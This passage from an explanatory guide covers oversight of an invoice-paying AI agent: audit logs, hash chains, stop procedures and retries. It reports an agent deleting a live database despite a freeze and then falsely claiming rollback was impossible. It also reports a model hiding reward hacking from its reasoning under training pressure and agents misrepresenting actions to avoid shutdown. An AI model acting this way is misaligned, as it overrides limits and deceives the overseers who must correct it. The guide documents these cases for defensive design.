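When the agents make the same mistakes, the third agent adds almost nothing except cost and more false alarms. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) notes that agents built on the same underlying model can fail together even when they appear independent.

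People and models can also make the same mistakes. In Anthropic's test, the classifier missed 116 dangerous commands. People caught only six of these, when they would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. Adding human approval would have raised the total caught only from 937 to 943.

Agents can also influence one another. Telukunta and colleagues cite experiments in which groups of 24 to 200 agents played repeated coordination games and developed shared conventions and collective biases that no individual agent had.

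Those agents were playing games, so the results don't directly measure how reviewers behave. They are still a reason to keep reviewing agents separate from the agents they check and from one another. If reviewing agents can see one another's decisions, they may develop a shared habit, such as skipping the purchase-order check.

Anthropic's classifier has some of this separation. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the content that tools return, so the explanations can't influence its decisions and text planted in a document can't reach it directly. When Anthropic included the excluded material, the classifier became worse at catching actions that exceeded the user's instructions. Excluding it also means the classifier can't identify where a value came from. For a payment, ordinary code can supply that information by labelling the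 account number "from an emailed invoice".

Using a different model and hiding the other reviewers' verdicts should reduce shared mistakes further, but using different evidence matters more. One clerk who phones the supplier has more evidence about whether an invoice is forged than three models that read only the invoice.

Agents may be more useful for choosing which actions people should review. In another part of Yan's experiment, a model reviewed the 18 actions and referred ten to people, including all seven that went beyond the task. People then approved those seven 46% of the time. If the system had refused all ten, it would have stopped every unwanted action but also three of the 11 the task required. The result shows that a good filter can lose much of its value when people approve what it flags, but it comes from a single set of 18 scripted actions, so it doesn't show that models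 are reliable filters.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. The Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses but not ordinary invoice payment, so these duties are more likely to apply to a company's hiring agent than to Maria's.

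Telukunta and colleagues argue that unaided people can't meet this requirement at scale. They rely on the law of requisite variety, a principle from the study of control systems that a controller needs a range of responses to match the range of problems it faces. In their test, human capacity multiplied by the help from tools must at least equal the peak variety of the agents' behaviour. The idea is sound, but the test is hard to use because companies have no agreed way to count the variety of an agent's behaviour or of a person's responses.

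The evidence suggests that companies can meet some parts of Article 14 more easily than others. Their engineers can build a stop button and test it. Companies can also warn reviewers about automation bias, but the experiments give little reason to think a warning is enough, since people who missed mistakes were often confident that they hadn't.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum detection rate, so a company has to show for itself that its oversight is effective. If a recruiter reviews a few shortlists a week, with time to read the applications and authority to change the ranking, the company could help show this by planting known errors in the shortlists and recording how many the recruiter catches. It would be very hard for the company to show that oversight is effective when one person approves 1,000 actions a day.

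## Recording what happened and who was responsible

Suppose Helen phones Northgate Supplies, someone there confirms the new account, and she approves the $7,400 payment. In March, Northgate complains that the money never arrived. An investigator must work out what happened three months earlier, and her company may since have changed the agent's model, its prompt and the payment rules. The investigator therefore relies on the audit log, a protected record of actions and decisions.

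### From an investigator's questions to a log record

The investigator's questions determine what the log must contain:

| Question | Fields that answer it |
|---|---|
| Who asked for the work, and which agent did it? | User, agent, running instance |
| Which version of the agent was it? | Configuration version, covering the model, prompt and tools |
| What had the agent read? | Data sources, with the version of each |
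| What exactly did it try to do? | Tool and full arguments |
| Which rules applied, and what was the outcome? | Policy version, facts used, decision, reasons |
| Who agreed, and what did they see? | Approver, time, contents of the screen, reason given |
| What happened next? | Result and the bank's reference |
| Which other records belong to this payment? | Trace identifier, entry number |

The system has to save each proposed action when the agent makes it, because the investigator can't answer these questions by running the agent again. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that an agent may act differently even when the prompts look identical, due to randomness in the model or changes in the data around it.

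The policy check is ordinary software, so an investigator can repeat it. *VeriWeave Govern* describes a system that stores the policy version, the evidence and the time with each decision, and can replay an old request under the rules that applied then. Suppose Maria's company lowers its limit for unreviewed payments from $2,000 to $1,000 in January. Without a record of the policy version, a proper $1,800 payment from December would look like a violation. Oswal and Cadeddu also keep every version of an action's definition, because a name such as "pay_invoice" may later mean something different.

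The entries for the $7,400 payment might look like this, with identifiers shortened:

```text
TRACE 7e41...c9                      7 December 2026, UTC

Entry 90412   09:02:11   PROPOSED
  User            maria
  Agent           invoice-agent, instance 3f7a
  Configuration   version 14
  Sources         Email 66120 and attachment (untrusted)
                  Order 48213
                  Northgate supplier record, version 9
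                  Report from supplier-check
  Action          pay_invoice: invoice 8841, $7,400.00,
                  account ending 9052

Entry 90413   09:02:11   DECIDED
  Policy          payments, version 31
  Facts           Account on file ends 4417
                  $7,400.00 unpaid on the order
  Decision        REVIEW: account differs, amount above $2,000

Entry 90431   14:18:40   APPROVED
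  Approver        helen
  Screen          Request 2207, saved copy e07b
  Reason          "Phoned 555-0142 at 14:10, accounts office
                  confirmed the new account"

Entry 90432   14:18:43   SENT
  Checks          Repeated, no change
  Result          Accepted by the bank, reference 5520918
```

The payment has four entries because the log is append-only, meaning programs can add entries but can't change or delete them. The system can't add Helen's name to the first entry later, so it writes a new entry.

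The enforcement point records the verified names of the user and agent, along with the version of the supplier's record, since someone may have edited that record by March. "Accepted by the bank" doesn't prove that Northgate received the money, but the investigator can use the bank's reference to ask where it went.

### Linking records across agents and tools

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a case in which several agents work together to approve payments or update records. One agent plans, another retrieves information and a third carries out the action, and the result is a payment error. Because each agent handled only part of the task and the logs are fragmented, the organisation can't tell which component or design choice caused the error or who is accountable for it.

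A trace identifier solves the problem of fragmented logs. The first program to handle a piece of work creates a long random number and sends it with every call it makes. Each program that receives the number writes it in its own log and passes it on. Each step, which engineers call a span, also has its own identifier and records the identifier of the step that started it. From these, the investigator can reconstruct the whole job:

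```text
invoice-agent            process invoice 8841
├─ purchasing system     read order 48213
├─ supplier-check        look up the account's history
│  └─ purchasing system  read the supplier's record
└─ payment gateway       check the proposed payment
   ├─ approval screen    show request 2207 to Helen
   └─ payment system     send $7,400
```

The investigator can compare supplier-check's report with the record it read. If supplier-check wrongly reported that Northgate had used the new account before, the error belongs to supplier-check and its owner, even though the invoice agent proposed the payment.

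The trace breaks if any program fails to pass on the trace identifier. This can easily happen at the approval gate, where hours may pass between the request and the payment, so the system should save the identifier with the approval request. The identifier does not prove who sent a call, because any program that sees it can copy it, so the log also needs each caller's authenticated identity.

#### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

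Linking records is easier if every program uses the same field names. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source project for collecting data about running software, is developing a shared set of these names for AI systems. The set covers model operations, agent steps, tool calls made through the Model Context Protocol, and the number of tokens (pieces of text) a model processes.

These conventions are unfinished. OpenTelemetry has moved them to a separate repository, according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, the notice on the old page.

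Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June and reports that on 21 August the repository still marked the conventions as "Development" and had no official release. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists several names that changed between versions, including "gen_ai.system", which became "gen_ai.provider.name". An investigator who searches only for the new name would miss records that use the old one.

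Maria's company can use the conventions if it records which version each program follows. It should define its own stable fields for the approver, policy version and payment decision. It should also keep the audit log separate from performance monitoring, because monitoring systems often save only a sample of traces, and an audit log must record every payment.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

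In the agencies' firewall example, checking the insider's permissions would have stopped the update agent from deleting the logs. The same check wouldn't stop a dishonest administrator who did have permission, or an agent that deleted the logs by mistake while freeing disk space. In either case, the organisation would also lose the evidence of what happened before the deletion.

The agencies therefore recommend isolating agents in environments where they cannot write to logs. The enforcement point can write the entries instead, using a credential that lets it add entries to a separate system but not change or delete them. Tools should also send their own entries, because the system that monitors the agent may not detect everything they do.

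For payments, the system should save the decision before any money moves. If it can't, it should refuse the payment. Oswal and Cadeddu warn that signing each entry before returning a decision makes requests queue behind one another. They propose saving the entry reliably, returning the decision and signing the entry shortly afterwards. This is faster but leaves a short period in which someone could alter the entry undetected. A company that pays a few hundred invoices a day can probably accept the delay of signing first.

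### Detecting later changes with a hash chain

Someone with administrator access may still be able to edit the log. A hash chain makes such edits detectable by including the previous entry's hash in the calculation of each new one. *VeriWeave Govern* gives the formula:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ Rᵢ)

Here Rᵢ is the new record, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, ‖ means joining the two, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. With invented four-character hashes, a short chain could look like this:

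| Entry | Record | Previous hash | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $900, paid without review | 0000 | 3b7e |
| 2 | $7,400 to account 9052, approved by Helen | 3b7e | a914 |
| 3 | $1,800, paid without review | a914 | 60cd |

If someone changes the account in entry 2 from 9052 to 4417 to hide where the money went, a checking program that recalculates that entry's hash gets e2f5 instead of a914. If the person also replaces a914 with e2f5 in entry 2, entry 3 still contains a914 as its previous hash. They would have to recalculate the hashes of entry 3 and every later entry to hide the change.

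Kodathala's gateway also numbers its entries. Its checker recalculates the hash chain from the beginning and reports the first break, distinguishing a missing number from a changed record or a wrong previous hash.

An attacker who controls the whole log can rebuild the chain, and deleting the newest entries leaves a shorter chain with no break in it. Both *VeriWeave Govern* and Kodathala therefore recommend protecting the latest hash outside the log. If an auditor receives that hash every night, the log will no longer match it if someone later rewrites the earlier entries. The hash is short and contains no readable payment details, so the company can share it without sharing the log.

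The checker can also fail. While building their own system, Oswal and Cadeddu found a checker that had checked nothing for fifty days but still reported that it was ready. A company can guard against this by regularly altering a test copy of the log and confirming that the checker raises an alarm.

#### Missing and false entries

A hash chain protects only the entries added to it. If the agent pays an invoice through a browser in which Maria is already logged in to the bank, the gateway records nothing and the chain remains valid. The numbering shows no gap, because the system never assigned a number to that payment. The company can find the payment by comparing the log with the bank statement.

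The chain also preserves false entries. Helen's entry shows that she reported phoning Northgate, but she may not have made the call, or may have used a number from the forged invoice. The phone system's call record is better evidence. An agent can also produce a false statement, such as "bank details unchanged", so the log should distinguish facts that the company's systems looked up from statements from a person or model.

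### Signed receipts and independent copies

Oswal and Cadeddu argue that a log one party writes, stores and displays is good enough for fixing software but not for settling a dispute with that party. Their system signs each entry and lets a customer export the records and check them with a separate program, without using the supplier's systems. The export must state the period it covers and whether it is complete, and the system must mark it as incomplete if it can't confirm that nothing is missing. Otherwise, someone could export only the harmless entries, and every one would pass the check.

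A signed receipt is evidence of a single action. Helen could keep one showing the amount and account she approved, which would protect her if someone later changed the log.

Kodathala's gateway issues a QR code receipt for each verified user message, containing identifiers, a hash of the message and an authentication code. In tests with 25 receipts under each of eight conditions, including compression, cropping and screenshots, 94% verified on average. The checker rejected all 25 receipts made with the wrong key, but two of the 25 undamaged receipts failed to verify. A receipt for a message doesn't show that a payment went through.

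These receipts also use the same secret key to create and check the code, so anyone who can check one could forge one. Kodathala acknowledges that they don't give an outsider proof of who issued them. A public-key signature does give that proof, because an auditor can check it without being able to create it. In Kodathala's test, the check on an ordinary public-key signature passed for every undamaged file and failed for every altered one. Maria's company can keep the original file, so the ordinary signature is the better choice.

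| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain in the company's own log | Edits by someone who doesn't rebuild the chain | A complete rewrite, or deletion of the newest entries |
| Hash chain with the latest hash held outside | A rewrite of anything before the last outside copy | Changes made before the next copy |
| Public-key signed receipt | The terms of one action, as the issuer recorded them | Other actions, including ones with no receipt |
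| Full copy held by an independent party | Which entries the company later changed or deleted | Events that the company never recorded |

Signed records still need outside copies. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that an operator with access to both the database and the signing system could rewrite the history and sign it again. Only someone with an earlier export could show that it had changed. For a small company, sending the latest hash to its auditor each night is an easy precaution. A full independent copy makes more sense where suppliers or regulators may dispute what an agent did, but it gives another organisation sensitive records to protect.

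### Recorded reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a company can save this text to give investigators useful leads. If the reasoning for the $7,400 payment repeats a sentence from the invoice about skipping the usual checks, prompt injection is a likely explanation. But the written reasoning can leave out things that influenced the model.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that shows how this can get worse. The training put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. During the run, signs of reward hacking (taking shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task properly) in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while its use of hacking-related terms fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

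*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the passage, which also describes a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. The figures come from one small run, so they aren't enough to estimate how often a payment agent's reasoning is incomplete. Even at the start, the model left about one hack in nine unmentioned.

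An investigator should therefore treat the agent's reasoning as a lead and use the recorded tool calls to establish what it did. If the reasoning includes "I checked the supplier's record" but the trace contains no such lookup, the agent probably didn't check it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend automatic alerts for differences between what an agent states it will do and what it does. A company that trains its own agent should avoid putting this kind of pressure on its reasoning, because the log could look cleaner while the agent's behaviour got worse.

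### Log volume, personal data and retention

Saving everything an agent reads and writes produces very large logs. The agencies warn that much of this material is repetitive and loosely structured, which makes the important events hard to find. Suppose a company makes 1,000 payments a day, and the four log entries for each payment total 5 kilobytes. The log grows by about 1.8 gigabytes a year. Saving another 500 kilobytes of model text per payment adds about 183 gigabytes a year. The company can save space by storing each document once and logging only a reference to it and its hash.

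Agents can also fill a log by repeating a failed request. Oswal and Cadeddu found that an agent is most likely to keep retrying an action that the system doesn't recognise. They keep one row for each unknown type of action and update it, instead of adding a row for every attempt. Refused payments should still have separate entries, because a series of slightly different attempts may reveal an attack.

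The log also contains personal data, such as a self-employed supplier's address and bank account, or the time Helen spends on each review. Data protection law may require the company to delete some of it, but deleting an entry would break the hash chain. Kodathala solves this by storing sensitive content in encrypted form outside the part that the chain covers. When the retention period ends, the system erases the content but keeps the decision and a hash of the content, so the chain can still be verified. It also adds an entry recording the erasure.

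The remaining hash can also expose private data. A bank account number, for example, is short enough that someone could hash every possible number until one matched. The company should add a long random value to the content before hashing it, store that value separately and erase it with the content.

Different parts of the log need different retention periods. The decision entries should last as long as the company's accounting records, which the law often requires it to keep for several years. The company can usually delete the full model text sooner, but if it had done so after 30 days, the investigator in March could not have seen what the agent had read. Six to twelve months is a reasonable starting point, and the company should suspend deletion as soon as a dispute begins.

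### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Three articles of the EU AI Act set logging duties for high-risk systems:

- **Article 12** requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works.
- **Article 19** requires the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, to keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months.
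- **Article 26** requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. It must also monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it.

The six-month minimum applies unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. The Act doesn't require a hash chain or an independent copy.

These duties don't apply yet. Amendments to the Act came into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that they moved the start date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that EU safety laws already cover, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Systems on the market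 before the relevant date may qualify for a grace period, and the amendments clarify its scope (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

Maria's agent probably falls outside these duties, but new work could change that. Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, notes that the Act treats AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The company would need to reassess its duties before letting the agent decide which self-employed customers could buy on credit.

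## Stopping, recovering and handing work back to people

A log can show later what went wrong, but during a failure the company has to decide whether the agent should try again, wait, stop or pass the work to a person. A response that is safe for one failure can make another worse. Repeating a failed lookup is usually harmless, but repeating a payment may send the money twice.

### Matching the response to the failure

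| Failure | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Tool unavailable | The supplier database doesn't respond | Retry a few times, then hold the invoice |
| Uncertain result | The bank doesn't confirm a payment | Find out whether the money moved |
| Refused action | The policy refuses a $12,000 payment | Stop and report the refusal |
| Missing approver | Helen is on leave | Ask another authorised reviewer, or keep holding the payment |
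| Abnormal behaviour | The agent looks up 300 suppliers in a minute | Suspend the agent and investigate |
| Harm already done | Money has gone to the wrong account | Block similar payments, try to recover the money and tell the people affected |

Song separates three ways for an agent to leave a task unfinished. The agent abstains when evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory, escalates when an accountable person should decide, and asks for clarification when the request is ambiguous. Recording which of these happened helps the company fix the cause. If forty invoices stop in a week because supplier records are out of date, the company needs to update the records rather than add reviewers.

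An agent can often do part of a job safely. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for assessing company agents, lists narrowing an action as a safe response to a failure. If one of fourteen invoices has a doubtful bank account, the agent can hold that one and pay the other thirteen. In one of Sure's examples, a finance agent may prepare a $75,000 payment, but the instruction can't go out until the payment has the required approvals.

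Several failures can happen at once. An outage in the company's login system could make Helen unreachable and prevent anyone from checking whether a payment went through. Telukunta and colleagues found that 82% of documented failures of agents in live use crossed several layers of their framework. The layers are single agents, groups of agents, human supervision and the running of whole fleets. The exact figure is uncertain because they defined the layers themselves and relied on public reports. Still, when one part fails, staff should check what else has stopped working, and the agent should follow the strictest response that applies.

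### When failing closed does harm

Failing closed suits most invoices because a supplier can usually wait a day. It would be dangerous for a hospital agent that sorts patients' messages and forwards urgent ones to a nurse. If the system blocks every message it can't check, and the checking service fails overnight, a message about chest pain stays unread until morning.

The agent shouldn't carry on without the check either, because an attacker could then get past the check by disabling it. The hospital should choose a default that doesn't depend on the failed component, such as sending every unchecked message to the nurse on duty, who would get too many messages but wouldn't miss any because of the failure. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents stop and escalate to a person when a situation is uncertain. In an urgent service, this works only if someone is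 always available to respond.

Stopping halfway can also do damage. Suppose an IT agent is moving a service to a new server and has switched off the old one when the policy check fails. Blocking its next action leaves customers with no service. A named engineer needs emergency access to finish or reverse the move, using a credential that expires quickly, and someone needs to review the log entry afterwards.

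Accounts payable has a few urgent cases too, such as an electricity bill on the day before disconnection. Maria's company can let two authorised people pay such a bill directly through the bank when its payment system is down. The agent shouldn't decide what counts as an emergency, since a forged invoice may also be marked urgent.

### Checkpoints in long tasks

Suppose a month-end job has 20 steps and each works 99% of the time. If errors are independent, the chance that all 20 succeed is:

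0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

Nearly one job in five therefore fails, even though each step succeeds 99% of the time. A checkpoint records the completed steps and their results so that the job can resume from that point. If the system detects every failure and can retry the failed step once, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time. The whole job then succeeds about 99.8% of the time.

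Checkpoints save little work in a short job. If each step has a 1% chance of failing, a 20-step job takes about 22 steps on average when it restarts from the beginning after every failure, and about 20 when it resumes from the last checkpoint. For a 200-step job, the averages are about 646 and 202. The more important reason to save progress, even in a short job, is that restarting can repeat payments and emails that have already gone out.

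If the agent misreads a blurred scan, it will probably misread it again. Errors often repeat in this way, so a retry helps less than a calculation that assumes independent errors would suggest. A checkpoint can also preserve a mistake that nobody has noticed. The system should validate each result before saving it, and store what the tools returned instead of the model's summary. When a job resumes after a long wait, the system should look up bank details and permissions again.

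### A payment request that times out

Suppose that after Helen approves the $7,400 payment, the payment system sends it to the bank and gets no reply. The request may never have arrived, the bank may have refused it, or the bank may have paid but its reply was lost. The company can't tell which happened. If the bank has already paid and the system sends the payment again, Northgate is paid twice and receives $14,800.

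An idempotency key prevents this. It is a unique label that lets a system recognise a repeated request and perform it only once:

1. Before the first attempt, the payment system creates the key "pay-2207" from the number of Helen's approval request, and saves it with the payment.
2. It sends the payment and the key to the bank.
3. The bank has not seen the key before, so it records the key and the payment in a single database step and sends the money.
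4. No reply arrives within 30 seconds. The payment system marks the result as "unknown" and sends the same request with the same key.
5. The bank recognises the key and returns the original result without paying again. If the first request never arrived, the bank treats this one as new and pays once.

Ordinary code should create the idempotency key, because a model that retries a payment might write a new key each time, and the bank would treat the retry as a new payment. The bank should also reject a repeated key if the amount or account has changed. Many services delete keys after a set period, perhaps a day, so a retry the following week may no longer be safe.

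The key doesn't detect an invoice that the company has entered twice, since each entry gets its own key. The rule against paying the same invoice twice has to prevent the second payment. The key also doesn't help if the agent responds to a timeout by paying through another route, such as a company card. The system should block every route for that invoice until the result of the first attempt is known.

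A retry with the same key is still the payment that Helen approved, so it doesn't need a new approval. Until the result is known, the $7,400 should keep counting towards any spending limit that applies. Otherwise, a run of timeouts could let the agent exceed the limit, because payments that had gone through wouldn't be counted.

Some banks and business systems don't accept idempotency keys. The company then has to ask the bank about the payment or wait for the statement, and reconcile the two sets of records:

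| Company's record | Bank's record | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Paid once | Mark the invoice as paid |
| Unknown | Refused, or cancelled for certain | Repeat the checks, then send the payment again |
| Unknown | Still processing | Wait |
| Unknown | Paid twice | Ask for one payment back and find out why the control failed |
| No entry | Paid | Investigate a possible theft or a route around the gateway |

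### Sagas and compensating actions

Some jobs change several systems, and no single database can undo all the changes together. *Sagas*, a 1987 paper by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, describes a way to handle this. They were concerned with database jobs that ran so long that locking the data until the end would hold up everyone else. A saga splits the job into smaller transactions that each finish separately. Each transaction has a compensating action, a new action that offsets it after it has completed.

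Suppose an agent buys printers for an office:

```text
T1  Reserve $5,000 in the budget    C1  Release the money
T2  Order the printers              C2  Cancel the order
T3  Pay a $1,000 deposit            C3  Request a refund
T4  Book an installer

If T4 fails:  T1, T2, T3, C3, C2, C1
```

The compensating actions run in reverse order. They don't restore the earlier state, because other people can act on the completed steps in the meantime. For example, the supplier may have packed the printers and may charge for cancelling.

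A compensating action can also fail or time out, so it needs its own idempotency key and a person to take over if it keeps failing. Putting the steps that are hardest to reverse last can often reduce the need for compensating actions. If the agent books the installer before it pays the deposit, a failed booking doesn't require a refund.

A programmer writes a saga in advance, so sagas are harder to use with agents, which choose their steps as they go. The gateway can keep a list of tools that change something, with a compensating action for each. Calls to tools without one are good candidates for human approval. Compensating actions must also pass the normal policy check, because an attacker could plant an instruction to "undo" a genuine order.

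A refund, a recalled email and a restored database are very different kinds of undoing:

| Completed action | Attempt to undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a database | Restore a backup | The loss of changes made after the backup |
| Paying the wrong account | Ask for the money back | The whole loss, if the recipient refuses or has disappeared |
| Emailing confidential prices | Recall the message | Everything the recipient has already read or copied |

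An organisation can use a good backup to restore data exactly as it was, without anyone else's agreement. Recovering a mistaken refund depends on the recipient, and recalling a message can't make someone forget a price they have read in it. IMDA similarly compares an agent that schedules meetings, which are easy to move, with one that emails people outside the organisation.

Companies should record how often an undo works instead of labelling actions "reversible". If a company recovers 30% of the money it sends to wrong accounts, a mistaken $7,400 payment costs it $5,180 on average.

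### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database during a test by Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025), which drew on Lemkin's posts. The project was under a "code and action freeze", meant to prevent changes to live systems, and the agent had been told not to proceed without human approval.

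The separation between development and live data failed. The agent had been instructed not to make changes during the freeze, but its access still let it delete the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would separate development and production databases automatically. The company also improved its rollback system and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. The separation is the most important of these changes because it works even when the agent doesn't follow an instruction.

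The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work. He tried one anyway and recovered the data. Staff should check the backup system directly, because an agent that has just made a serious mistake is a poor source of advice on whether the damage can be repaired. The agent's statement that it had "panicked" is equally weak evidence of why it deleted the data.

A rollback can remove good work and evidence along with the damage. The Stack quotes an explanation that Replit's rollback, for example, affects the entire development environment, including edits, database changes and the conversation with the AI. A company should copy the logs and current state before it restores anything.

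### Failing a task instead of working around a rule

When an agent is refused, it may look for another way to finish its task. Microsoft addressed this in a draft code of conduct for its in-house models, published on 14 September 2026 (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), a model must fail a task rather than work around a restriction, and must accept being shut down.

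For the invoice agent, this would mean reporting that it can't make a $12,000 payment instead of splitting the payment into smaller ones.

Woollacott (2026) explained in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that Microsoft was not yet using its draft code of conduct to train its models. The company planned to publish a revised version towards the end of the year and use it to guide model development from 2027. The draft is therefore evidence of what Microsoft intends, but not yet of how its models behave.

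It is still worth training a model to follow the rule, because an agent that keeps looking for a way around a block will sometimes find one, but the training can't replace the block itself. Companies can support the rule by counting a properly reported refusal as a correct result. If they measure an agent only by how many invoices it completes, they will tend to choose versions that evade restrictions.

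### Retry limits, circuit breakers and reduced modes

Retries help with brief faults, but they can turn a small problem into a large one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical system in which planning, retrieval and execution agents keep revising their plans and passing unclear tasks to one another. The extra calls strain the system until parts of it fail. Agents then produce false outputs, which other agents accept as true, and one agent selects a malicious tool.

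Nested retries multiply. If three programs in a chain each try a failed call three times, the tool at the end can receive 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests. It is better to let only one program retry, with a growing wait between attempts and a fixed maximum number of attempts.

Cyber Sierra, a compliance software company in Singapore, limits how often its agent may revise an answer. The agent answers security questionnaires using a client's documents. According to IMDA, one check uses a model to judge whether the evidence supports the answer, and another gives numerical scores for qualities such as relevance. If the answer hasn't passed both checks within three iterations, the system ends the run. The limit stops the agent from rewriting an unsupported answer until it happens to pass, though three is a design choice and not a general standard. When a run ends this way, the unanswered question should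 go to a person.

A circuit breaker stops calls to a tool that keeps failing. After five failures in a minute, for example, it "opens" and blocks further calls immediately, which gives the tool time to recover. After a few minutes it lets one test call through. If the test succeeds, normal calls resume, and if it fails, the wait starts again. The test should be a harmless lookup, never a real payment. If the breaker opened because the agent itself behaved abnormally, it should stay open until a person has investigated.

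When part of the system is down, the agent may be able to continue in a reduced mode:

| What has failed | What the agent may still do |
|---|---|
| Approval application | Make payments that need no review, while the others wait |
| Supplier database | Read invoices and prepare queries, but propose no payments |
| Policy decision point | Draft work that has no effect outside the agent's own workspace |
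| Model provider | Nothing, while a fixed workflow pays simple electronic invoices through the usual checks |

A reduced mode should remove abilities and keep the remaining checks. If a company raised the limit for acting without review from $2,000 to $5,000 during an outage to clear a backlog, an attacker would have a reason to cause an outage. A company should also test and approve a backup model before switching to it.

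Telukunta and colleagues propose adjusting an agent's autonomy to its recent record. They borrow the error budget from engineers of large online services, who accept a certain amount of failure over a period and become more cautious as they use it up. Maria's company might accept five wrong payments a month. After three, it could lower the limit for payments made without review to $500, and after five it could send every payment for review.

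An error budget responds well to gradual decline, but it reacts too slowly to a single disastrous payment. It also counts only the errors that somebody finds, so a company that stops auditing would appear to have plenty of budget left.

### Stopping an agent

IMDA suggests reviewing minor alerts at a scheduled time, pausing the agent after more serious ones until a person has assessed them, and considering terminating it and switching to a fallback in a catastrophe. The company should write down in advance which alerts belong in each group. It is also sensible to let any clerk pause the agent but only its owner restart it, because an unnecessary pause usually does less harm than a late one.

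The stop mechanism can't rely on the agent's cooperation. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down. A faulty agent might also simply fail to process the message. Each of these steps therefore works from outside the agent:

1. **Block the agent at the gateway.** The gateway refuses every new tool call from that identity, including calls with a valid token.
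2. **Halt scheduling.** Otherwise the system may start a fresh copy of the agent at the next hour or when the next email arrives.
3. **Revoke its credentials.** This covers certificates, access tokens and any API keys, and also the right to renew them. It matters most for tools that the agent can reach without going through the gateway.
4. **Stop its sub-agents.** The trace identifier shows which agents received work from it. Each may have its own token, which can remain valid after the first agent's token has gone.
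5. **Hold queued actions.** Payments, scheduled emails and approval requests may be waiting in other systems, and some would run without any further call from the agent.
6. **Check actions already under way.** The bank may have accepted a payment seconds before the block, so someone has to find out whether they can still cancel it.

Staff should keep the agent's logs and saved state until the investigation ends. They can run the first five steps from a single command, so nobody has to remember them under pressure.

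Blocking only the renewal of credentials is much slower. At ten actions a minute, an agent with a newly issued 60-minute token can take up to 600 more actions, and one with a 5-minute token can take up to 50. But with 5-minute tokens, each agent needs 288 renewals a day instead of 24, and a login system failure of more than five minutes stops every agent. Spending limits reduce the harm from a late stop. If the company's $15,000 daily limit on unreviewed payments works, an agent can't send more than that without review, even if it attempts 600 more payments.

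In the Binance theft of October 2026, attackers emptied five wallets within four minutes, which shows how little time there may be to intervene. The stolen credentials still worked on the day of the theft, and no automatic limit stopped the withdrawals in time. The attackers were people, not a malfunctioning agent, but the timing matters in either case because a person can hardly read an alert, understand it and act within four minutes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. For payments, such a rule should act first and notify a person afterwards.

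Before restarting the agent, the company may need to return it to an earlier version. Song recommends rolling back the prompts, tools, knowledge and policy together, because an old prompt may not work properly with a new tool. This restores the agent's earlier behaviour but does not undo anything it has already done. The company still has to review the payments the faulty version made, including those nobody has complained about.

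### Handing over unfinished work

A person who takes over needs to know what has already happened and what is still uncertain. AWS recommends giving reviewers the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and a history of the steps. Song adds that a handover should separate known facts from hypotheses and state its limitations. For the payment that timed out, Maria might receive this:

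```text
HANDOVER: INVOICE 8841               7 December, 14:25 UTC

Stopped because   The bank has not confirmed the payment
Completed         Order matched
                  Helen approved request 2207
                  Payment sent at 14:18:43, key pay-2207
                  Same request sent again at 14:19:13
Not known         Whether the bank has paid
Agent's guess     The bank's service is down (not confirmed)

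DO NOT            Create another payment for this invoice
Next step         Ask the bank for the status of pay-2207
Invoice due       11 December
Other work        6 invoices waiting, none started
```

Ordinary code should fill in everything except the agent's guess. Without the warning, Maria might see an unpaid invoice and pay it by hand, causing the double payment that the idempotency key is meant to prevent. The system should also lock the invoice to her while she works on it, so a restarted agent can't pick it up again.

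Stopping the agent completely hands people far more work than one failed payment does. If the agent processes 300 invoices a day and a clerk needs eight minutes for each, that is 40 hours of work. Two clerks working eight hours each can process 120, which leaves 180 on the first day. The company needs to decide in advance which invoices come first, such as those for essential services or with a deadline that day, so that an electricity bill doesn't wait behind invoices for stationery.

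### Keeping people who can still do the work

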